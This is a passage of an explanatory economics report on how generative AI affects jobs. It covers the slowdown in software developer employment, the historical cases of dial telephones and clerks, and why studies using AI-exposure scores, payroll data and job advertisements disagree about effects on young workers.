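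Crane and Soto tried to separate these causes from AI. They calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. A rise in interest rates or the end of a boom should shrink a whole industry without changing its mix of occupations much, so a fall in the coders' share suggests a cause specific to coding. Since November 2022, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have at a constant share, which amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs over three years.

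The estimate is fragile in some respects. When Crane and Soto made their group of coding occupations narrower or wider, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The gap opened mainly in mid-2024, but a formal test dated the break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test did not distinguish the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI.

More importantly, the method would miss many of the jobs created when cheaper software raises demand. If AI makes an industry's products cheaper and the industry grows, the predicted number of coders grows with it, so the method does not count the extra jobs as an effect of AI. When Crane and Soto applied the same calculation to bank tellers, it showed a large loss even though the number of tellers was flat, because banking as a whole was growing. The 3 points are therefore closer to an estimate of the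 labour AI saves than of its total effect on jobs.

From 2022, American tax law also required firms to spread the deduction for research spending, which includes most developers' pay, over several years instead of taking it all in the first. This made developers more expensive in the short run and might have reduced hiring of developers in particular. The industry comparison could not rule this out. One study found that the change cut research spending, but a larger one found no fall in firms' own research. The slowdown in coder employment also appears in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should matter less, so tax is unlikely to be the main cause.

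Building AI takes developers, which pushes employment up. Crane and Soto put the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at under 15,000. Multiplying that by six, to allow for start-ups and the AI groups at other large companies, gives at most 90,000 people, or less than 2 per cent of American coders. But if all 90,000 were developers in new jobs, they would make up more than a fifth of Bessen's increase of 400,000 since 2022. The true share must be lower, since many of these people are not developers and some already had their jobs in 2022.

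### Deciding, executing and delivering

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, design and write the code, and deliver the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for its faults. The paper argues that AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

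Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI agents led these developers to write eight times as many lines of code but release only 30 per cent more software. The bottleneck formula gives the same 30 per cent increase if writing code had taken up 23 per cent of their time and became instant. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite earlier surveys that put the share of time developers spend coding anywhere from 9 to 61 per cent, so 23 per cent is plausible. However, releases can contain different amounts of code, so counting them may understate the gain.

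Narayanan and Kapoor do not think better models will remove the other layers. Someone has to weigh what users want, what the company can afford and what the law requires. Once a firm can leave a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decisions that set firms apart move to a higher level. Delivery needs a person because customers and courts want somebody to hold responsible. An engineer also has to understand a system to make decisions about it or answer for it, and that takes time even when AI wrote the code.

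This would explain why programmer jobs have declined while developer jobs have not, since programmers, as officially described, mostly write code. It may also explain why firms prefer experienced people, who do more of the work of deciding what to build and checking the code.

Narayanan and Kapoor also examined companies that blamed AI for layoffs and found other reasons each time. When Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, its chief executive cited AI, but an investor had been pressing the company to cut costs. New York State asks firms that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Firms may have reasons not to report automation as a cause. Employers who need fewer developers can also hire fewer instead of laying people off, and Crane and Soto find the slowdown in hiring.

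### If agents decide and deliver as well

AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tasks of that length usually require the agent to interpret an unclear request, choose between designs, run tests and correct its own mistakes, so it already does some of the deciding and delivering as well as the execution. In October 2026 GitHub reported that agents were involved in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. The consulting firm Deloitte thinks the most likely outcome is a "self-driving engineering core", in which agents do most of the work of building and operating software and people do the work that requires judgement.

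Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they expect people to hand over more decisions and to supervise agents much as a crane operator controls a crane. The disagreement is about how many people that takes. Even if human decisions keep moving to a higher level, there may be fewer of them to make there. A company that once had fifty engineers making small design choices may need only five people to decide which products to offer, and those five might come from sales or finance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that lawyers, for example, will make their own legal software, because earlier hopes that everyone would program in languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL were not met. But people had to write the code themselves in those languages, whereas an agent writes it for them.

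The argument about responsibility also depends partly on how reliable AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that shipping important code without understanding it would threaten a company's survival because today's AI makes so many mistakes. That reason weakens as mistakes become rarer. Even then, they say, society can choose to keep people accountable through law and custom, but this is more a proposal than a prediction. They also describe software as a field with very few regulatory barriers, so a firm that cut its human reviewers would often break no rule. Competition could then push other firms to do the same, at least for software whose failures do little harm.

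The ratio of code to releases would help to settle whether AI can do much of the deciding and delivering. If it can't, the number of releases per developer should rise slowly however good the agents become. A jump in that number, with the software still working, would mean that AI is taking over more of that work. The GitHub result of 30 per cent is one early measurement, and researchers would have to repeat it with newer agents to see whether the figure is rising or falling.

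### How to tell when demand is running out

Bessen expects developer jobs to hold up for now but warns that demand for software could become satiated, as demand for cloth did. Some early signs of this would be easier to observe than the price of software.

The most useful measure is total spending in dollars. Once demand is inelastic, each price cut reduces total spending, so spending on software would start to grow more slowly than people's incomes and might then fall. Measuring spending does not require a price index, which avoids the measurement problems above. With a reliable price index, we could also compare the growth of output with the growth of output per developer. If the 9.3 per cent covers the years since 2003, output has grown about 2.2 times as fast as output per developer. The number of developers would start to fall when that ratio dropped below 1.

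Another sign would be that developers produce more software but people don't use more of it. In the part of the GitHub study that looked at mobile apps, developers released more apps, but use did not rise. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that consumer apps compete for limited attention, whereas businesses still have many processes that software could take over. Most software engineers already work for firms outside the software industry, so satiation would matter most there. Managers at those firms would finish the projects on their waiting lists sooner and find little to add.

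The number of developers could fall either because demand for software was satiated or because agents did the whole job. Software output would differ between the two cases. Its growth would slow if demand were satiated, but if agents were replacing developers, firms would keep producing more software every year with fewer people.

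## Effects on workers and jobs elsewhere in the economy

Once buyers have as much of a product as they want, further price cuts leave them with more money to spend on other things. That spending can support jobs in trades unrelated to the one that shrank.

### Where the saving goes

In a hypothetical town, 100 workers each earn $100 a day and spend it all on bread and haircuts. Wages are the only cost of producing either. Fifty bakers each make 100 loaves a day, which sell for $1 apiece, and fifty barbers each give ten haircuts a day at $10. Then new ovens, which cost almost nothing, let each baker make 200 loaves. The price falls to 50 cents, and the town buys 6,000 loaves a day instead of 5,000. Thirty bakers can make that many, so the other 20 lose their jobs.

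The town now spends $3,000 a day on bread instead of $5,000. If people spend the other $2,000 on haircuts, the barbers give 700 a day instead of 500 and need 20 more barbers. The same 100 people have work, and the town gets more bread and more haircuts. Someone who studied only bakers would report that employment fell by 40 per cent. In a real economy, people would spread the $2,000 over hundreds of products, and few trades would gain enough workers for anyone to notice, let alone trace the gain to the ovens.

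But the $2,000 that customers save is also the $2,000 that the 20 bakers no longer earn. If the bakers have nothing to spend, the town's income falls to $8,000. The town still spends $3,000 on bread, which leaves $5,000 for haircuts, the same as before, so the barbers have no reason to hire. The new jobs appear only if something keeps total spending up in the meantime. The bakers might live on savings or unemployment benefits, or a central bank might cut interest rates so that people borrow and spend more.

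The result also depends on how much the machine saves. If the ovens instead cost 46 cents for every loaf they bake, the price of a loaf falls only to 96 cents, and people buy the same amount of bread as before.

| | Before | Cheap ovens | Expensive ovens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.96 |
| Loaves sold | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Bakers | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Spending on haircuts | $5,000 | $7,000 | $5,200 |
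| Barbers | 50 | 70 | 52 |
| Paid to oven makers | $0 | $0 | $2,300 |

The expensive ovens remove 25 bakers' jobs and leave the town only $200 a day to spend on other things, enough for two barbers. The remaining $2,300 goes to the oven makers. That would pay 23 people to build the ovens by hand at the same wage, but the makers may be abroad or keep much of the money as profit. Economists sometimes call this "so-so" automation. The machine is just cheap enough for a firm to prefer it to a worker, but not cheap enough to make anyone much richer.

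### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe three effects that together determine the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the extra demand for people in the remaining tasks, in the same industry or another, because production has become cheaper. For example, if new ovens replace bakers and make bread cheaper, customers may spend the savings on haircuts. The bakers lose jobs through displacement, and barbers gain them through the productivity effect, which is weak when the ovens are expensive. The third effect, reinstatement, comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. In their framework, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation raises it only when the productivity effect is larger than the displacement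 effect.

The arithmetic resembles the employment equation, with money in place of headcount:

total wages = value of output × labour's share of that value

Suppose an industry's output is worth $100 million and its workers receive 60 per cent, or $60 million. Automation raises the value of output to $110 million but cuts the workers' share to 50 per cent, so total wages fall to $55 million. Firms would have to create enough new tasks to raise that share to about 54.5 per cent for total wages to return to $60 million.

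Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate each effect for the United States. They attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. The workers' share of national income has also fallen by 10 per cent since the early 2000s, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026). But Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry data do not count new kinds of work directly, so they infer new tasks from changes in measures such as labour's share, which can also change for other reasons.

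### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The US Census Bureau asks people to write their occupation in their own words. Its clerks sort the answers with an index of about 35,000 job titles. When they keep finding a title that is not in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of this index to find the new titles in each decade. They excluded rewordings of existing titles, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

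"Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. Much of this work existed earlier, but too few people did it for the title to be listed. New titles often come from changes in taste or income rather than an invention, and most are specialised versions of older jobs.

Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. The Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so they assumed that if a third of an occupation's titles were new, a third of its workers held new ones. In the handwritten census answers from 1940, occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in those titles, but the increase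 was less than proportional.

A newer estimate is much lower. The MIT Stone Center reports that 18 per cent of workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, using data that include people's own written answers. If both figures were right, about 40 per cent of today's workers would have job titles that appeared between 1940 and 1970, more than twice the share with titles that appeared since. That is hard to believe, so the 60 per cent figure is probably too high. Even by the lower estimate, a forecaster in 1970 would have left out jobs that 18 per cent of workers later held.

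Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations to see where the new job titles come from. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation for laundry workers. A 1999 patent for a way to strengthen fingernails counted as augmentation for beauty workers, because it gave them something new to sell.

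Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles and more workers. Automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. The results held when Autor and colleagues used only the patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the results arose because inventors were drawn to growing occupations. The job losses linked to automation have become larger since 1980, while the gains linked to augmentation have not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

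A wave of automation does not by itself produce new work in the trade it affects. The new work may also suit different people from those displaced. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid personal and health services.

### When telephones got dials

In 1920 a telephone call needed an operator to connect two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2 per cent of working women in the United States were operators. The share was 4 per cent among young, white, American-born working women, the group from which the telephone company AT&T recruited almost all its operators. AT&T then began installing equipment that let callers dial for themselves, and by 1940 this equipment served 60 per cent of the company's telephones.

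Cities switched to dial telephones one at a time, and each switch took a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to compare how employment changed in 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with how it changed in more than 2,500 that did not. The dates come from company archives and thousands of newspaper pages. City size was the main factor in whether a city switched, so the comparison allows for different employment trends in larger and smaller cities.

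After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to trace those who had changed their names when they married. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, in cities that switched and cities that did not.

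Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be telephone company operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women elsewhere, though in different occupations.

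| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16 to 25 after a switch (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |

Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, at similar pay. Teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less. The finding that overall employment did not fall is also imprecise. The switch eliminated operator jobs equal in number to 0.66 per cent of all young women in these cities, working or not, and the margin of error on the change in employment was about 0.84 percentage points either way. The data are therefore only weak evidence that all of the lost jobs were replaced rather than none, although the growth in the other occupations makes replacement more likely.

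Telephone service didn't get cheaper, so lower prices can't explain the new jobs. AT&T passed none of its saving on to customers and used the cost of the equipment to argue for higher rates. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. If some other technology had arrived at the same time as dialling, one would expect electricians or lorry drivers to become more common after a switch, but they didn't. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to write up patients' notes.

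This did not happen everywhere. Employment fell after the switch in cities that the early Great Depression hit hardest, because customers had little to spend, much as the barbers in the two-product town would not hire while the bakers had no income. New demand for young women was also weaker in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men. And operators were a small part of the workforce while offices were hiring fast. A technology that affected many occupations at once would require far more new work to make up for the lost jobs, and AI might do some of that work.

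The replacement jobs can also be worse. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a Latin American economy in which about half of all workers are informal, without contracts or social insurance. When AI replaces formal workers in the simulation, they move into informal work, so a count of people in work would miss much of the harm.

### When pay and employment move in opposite directions

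Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980. A forecaster who scored jobs by how much of their work computers could do would have expected similar results for the two. Autor and Thompson show in *Expertise* (2025) that wages rose and employment fell for accounting clerks, while wages fell and employment rose for inventory clerks.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
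|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left to each group of clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but still solved problems and made decisions. That work takes training, so fewer people qualified and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their work, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. Most adults can do the counting, weighing and shelving that remained, so more people took the job and pay fell.

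The argument depends on each worker having to do all the tasks that remain in the job, as in a strong bundle. If the firm could give the easy tasks to lower-paid workers, automating those tasks would not change who qualifies for the rest.

Losing tasks therefore affects an occupation in two ways. With fewer tasks, demand for the occupation falls, and employment tends to fall with it. If the remaining tasks need more or less expertise than before, the supply of people who can do them also changes, which moves pay and employment in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by matching official task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They measured expertise by the words in each description, on the theory that describing specialised work takes rare words specific to one field. Relative to other occupations, those whose remaining tasks needed more expertise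 gained pay and lost workers, while the opposite happened in those whose tasks needed less.

Telephone operators followed the same pattern as accounting clerks. Dialling removed the simplest calls from their work and left long-distance, information and emergency calls, for which companies wanted experienced staff. The remaining job was more skilled, but it was no longer open to beginners. Young, white, American-born women made up more than two thirds of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 and 28 per cent in 1940.

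Average pay in a shrinking occupation can also mislead, because it covers only the people who are still there. If the least expert accounting clerks left, the average would have risen even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. That could explain the lost jobs without any change in expertise, though it would not so easily explain why pay rose by 39 per cent. Their model rules out this possibility by assuming that demand for each occupation's work is elastic.

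## How AI's effect on employment is measured, and why studies disagree

Autor and Thompson could compare clerks' jobs in 1980 with their jobs almost forty years later. Researchers who study generative AI have had four years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they can't observe how many people would have jobs today without generative AI. So they compare workers whom AI should affect a lot with workers it should affect little. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the usual method. Researchers match each occupation's exposure score, or a measure of how much people use AI for its tasks, to employment records, and check whether employment grew more slowly in highly exposed occupations after a certain date. Other studies score firms instead of occupations, or count job advertisements instead of jobs.

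### What a comparison between groups leaves out

Suppose a country has 100 workers in occupations exposed to AI and 100 in occupations that AI can't do at all. The arrival of AI is the only change over three years. Here are three things that could happen.

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap in growth | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts exposed jobs and affects nothing else | 80 | 100 | −20 points | 180 |
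| AI also makes people richer, and they spend more on everything | 100 | 120 | −20 points | 220 |
| Workers who lose their jobs spend less on everything | 70 | 90 | −20 points | 160 |

In all three cases, a researcher who compares the two groups finds that employment in exposed occupations grew 20 percentage points less than elsewhere. But total employment fell by 10 per cent in the first case, rose by 10 per cent in the second and fell by 20 per cent in the third.

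In the simplest version of the method, the researcher fits the equation

growth in an occupation's employment = g + (b × exposure)

where g is the growth that all occupations share and b is the additional growth, usually negative, that goes with exposure. The comparison gives a good estimate of b if nothing else sets the two groups apart. AI can also change g, but so can population growth, interest rates and government spending, and the comparison can't separate them. Macroeconomists call this the missing-intercept problem.

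The comparison can also count the same job change twice. In the town with the new ovens, 20 workers moved from baking to cutting hair, so the number of bakers fell by 40 per cent and the number of barbers rose by 40 per cent. A researcher who treated the barbers as an unaffected comparison group would report a gap of 80 percentage points, although all 100 people still had work.

Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI captures some growth in demand. If cheaper tax returns bring in new clients, the count of preparers includes the additional ones but not the advisers and receptionists who serve the same clients. If those other occupations are less exposed, their growth makes preparers' job growth look weaker by comparison. Controls can hide more of the growth in demand. Some studies compare workers within the same firm and let each firm have its own growth rate, so that a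 firm in trouble doesn't distort the result. But if AI lets a firm cut its prices, win customers and hire in every department, these studies attribute that expansion to the firm rather than to AI.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows the full-time employees of a fixed set of these firms, 3.5 to 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

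| Full-time employees | Change in number, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed groups | −11% |

For every 100 young workers in each group of occupations in 2022, there are now 89 in the more exposed group and 110 in the less exposed one. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The 19 per cent is easy to misread as the share of jobs lost, which was 11 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed group, which may include graduates who would otherwise have taken an exposed job.

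Experienced workers show no such gap. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. The 11 per cent fall among people aged 22 to 25 in those groups amounts to less than 0.7 per cent of all the jobs in the data, because that age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. The study finds no widespread displacement.

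Young people's employment fell behind because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left or lost their jobs fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and at least as much in the exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slowdown in hiring would follow that pattern.

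Other results make the cause less clear. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group of occupations fell about 18 points behind the least exposed group, but only 9 points behind after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is hard to know which figure is better. The smaller one would be better if schools and universities taught less during the pandemic, because employers might then have become less keen on recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. The larger one would be better if AI is good at what graduates learn from textbooks, because the adjustment would then remove part of AI's effect. More data of the same kind would not help much, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed group.

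The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, put the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers at 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that included zero. The ADP figure for the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. In education, health care and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while the ADP data show it growing 7 points more slowly. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey's answers in 2024, which may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at small or new firms, which are scarce in the ADP sample.

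### Measuring exposure with share prices

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, the study that found no link between three standard exposure scores and firms' job advertisements, measures exposure in a completely different way. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* starts from the weekly growth in the number of tokens that AI agents use on OpenRouter. For each listed American company, it estimates

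company's return = constant + (β × growth in agents' tokens) + (m × market's return)

over 26 weeks. The company's β is its exposure. It is high if the shares tend to rise in weeks when people use agents much more than before, after allowing for the stock market as a whole. The study then links 1,784 companies to 34.8 million of their job advertisements.

A company with a β one standard deviation above the average, which would be higher than that of roughly five companies in six, had 2.1 per cent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. The study also looks at the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, using each company's β from just before the release to measure its exposure. Over the six months after the release, advertisements grew 4.73 per cent less for each additional standard deviation of exposure. Before the release, more and less exposed companies did not differ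 significantly.

The shortfall was mostly in non-senior jobs, at 4.5 per cent, and the estimate for senior jobs was statistically insignificant. Advertisements that asked for experience with AI tools hardly changed, but they were only about 2 per cent of the total. Advertised pay did not fall.

These are relative effects too. If the average company placed 10 per cent more advertisements after the release than before, one that was a standard deviation more exposed would have placed about 5 per cent more. The study removes anything that affects every company in a given month, so if agents had made the whole economy grow faster, the extra vacancies would not appear in its results.

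It is also unclear what the share-price measure captures. A company's shares might rise with the use of agents because investors expect it to save on staff, or because it sells something that AI developers need. On average, makers of consumer durables have the highest exposure and health companies the lowest, which people would not expect from asking which jobs an agent could do. The study checked the measure against companies' later reports to investors. More exposed companies were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents, compared with an average of 5.5 per cent, but exposure explained less than 1 per cent of the differences between companies. Random noise in the measure would usually hide a link with job advertisements rather than create one, so noise alone is a weak reason to dismiss the result. The greater risk is that companies whose shares rise with the use of agents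 differ in some other way that affected hiring after September 2025.

### Jobs that change while the score stays fixed

Most exposure measures give each occupation a fixed score, but employers can change a job's tasks without changing its title. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which tasks AI could speed up substantially. They then examined why average exposure had changed.

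In a simplified example, a publisher advertises 50 writing jobs, with 80 per cent of their tasks exposed to AI, and 50 warehouse jobs, with 20 per cent exposed. Average exposure is 50 per cent. Two years later it advertises 40 writing jobs, now with 70 per cent of tasks exposed because they include more interviewing, and 60 warehouse jobs. Average exposure is now 40 per cent. If only the mix of jobs had changed, the average would have fallen by 6 points, and if only the writers' tasks had changed, by 5. These add up to 11 points, 1 more than the actual fall, because the change in tasks applies to fewer writing jobs once the mix has changed.

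In the real advertisements from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, Wang and colleagues attribute 52 per cent of the fall in exposure to firms changing which jobs they advertise, 39.5 per cent to firms changing the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest to the interaction of the two. For senior jobs, they attribute 71 per cent to changes in which jobs firms advertise.

A researcher who uses fixed AI-exposure scores for occupations measures only changes in the mix of occupations and misses changes in the work within each one. If an occupation kept all its workers because employers gave them new tasks, the comparison would show no effect.

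The timing is a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. Average exposure to AI rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered, while AI use kept growing. The fall coincided with firms cutting back after the pandemic hiring boom, and many of the jobs they had over-recruited for, such as software developer, are highly exposed.

### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, whether or not anyone is using it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 about their actual use of AI. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone's pay and hours.

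One study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, the effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the margin of error ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The same was true of daily users, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change how many people they employed, hired or lost, including people early in their careers.

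Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at others, which is evidence against AI as the cause.

AI could still be responsible in several ways. Even where employers did nothing to encourage chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work, so the comparison group was using AI too. Firms might stop recruiting juniors before adopting AI because they expect to need fewer of them. A firm without AI might also lose customers to one that has it, and then both would employ fewer people than before. The data end in December 2024, nine months before Claude Code 2.0, so they cover chatbots but not the agents in the share-price study.

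The work itself did change in Denmark. About 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks as a result, such as checking AI's output, at workplaces where the employer promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 per cent where the employer did not. Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. According to the summary in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2026) similarly find that at other firms AI reduces demand for exposed tasks, but that workers' moves to other tasks and the growth of firms that adopt AI offset much of the effect on employment. Some of that growth may come at the expense of rivals, however, so the offset at adopting firms may not hold for the occupation as a whole.

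Surveys of employers can appear to contradict one another because their questions differ. The Banque de France (2026), France's central bank, reports that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster growth in employment, though this may only be because growing firms have more money to spend on AI. Genre and Parpais, also of the bank, report that firms in a survey of some 7,000 French companies early in 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative impact on employment over three years. A firm can expect to add staff and also expect AI to reduce the number it adds.

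### Hiring, headcount and the business cycle

Studies of job advertisements tend to find larger and earlier effects than studies of employment, and this would happen even if both covered the same firms. Suppose an office has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. Every year 25 of them turn 26, and the office hires 25 graduates aged 22. Then it cuts hiring to 20 a year. Advertisements fall by 20 per cent at once, but the number of young employees falls only to 95 after one year and to 80 after four. Nobody has lost a job, and the number of older employees does not change until the smaller intakes start to turn 26.

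The figures in the example do not show why the office cut its hiring, since a recession or a rise in interest rates would produce the same ones. American firms have both hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022, which protects those who already have jobs and hurts those looking for a first one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out several of these explanations. When they adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to interest rates in the past, the gap for the youngest workers went from 17.9 points to 17.8. That record dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may be a poor guide to how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked, and leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference.

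The pandemic explains part of the decline but not all of it. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by the middle of 2020, then fell 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise by about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The other 17 took young people's relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for how much of the work people could do from home. They argue that firms have less reason to hire beginners who won't be working beside colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with the payroll records and found that the link remained.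 Lambert and Schindler define junior workers by the level of their role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, and nobody has yet shown whether that accounts for the different results.

Canadian evidence suggests that AI is not the main cause of recent weakness in job growth. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30 and for people without a degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The weaker growth for people without a degree would be surprising if AI were the main cause, because exposed jobs are more likely to require one. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame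 for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a later study by the same agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring.

Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that youth unemployment in Canada is worst among teenagers. More than 20 per cent of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labour force were unemployed by the middle of 2026, and weak hiring accounted for over 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment. Teenagers mostly look for work in places like shops and restaurants, which have some of the lowest exposure of any industry in Wang and colleagues' data. So the Canadian and American results need not conflict. AI could be reducing the hiring of 23-year-old analysts while something else keeps 17-year-olds out of restaurants, and a study that groups everyone under 30 together would mostly pick up the larger effect. Bank of Canada researchers compared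 occupations instead of ages and found that the risk of unemployment has risen in highly exposed ones since 2019, because people are having more trouble finding work, not because more are leaving or losing it. That period includes the pandemic and its aftermath, which may have contributed to the rise.

Companies' explanations for layoffs add little evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from DG Trésor, part of the French Treasury, reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and information technology, where exposure is high, but that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. Blaming AI may make a company look more modern than admitting it hired too many people. Even accurate announcements would miss most of the change in the American data, because firms there reduced hiring instead of dismissing people.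 California may be an exception, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs there.

### Which findings can be true together

Many of the disagreements disappear when we consider whom each study covers and what it compares. The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* concludes that AI has had a muted effect on total US employment but a negative one on junior workers in highly exposed occupations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young exposed workers in Britain. The share-price study also finds the losses outside senior jobs. It finds no effect when it uses ordinary exposure scores, but this is consistent with the other results, since a decline among the youngest workers might hardly change the total number of jobs a company advertises.

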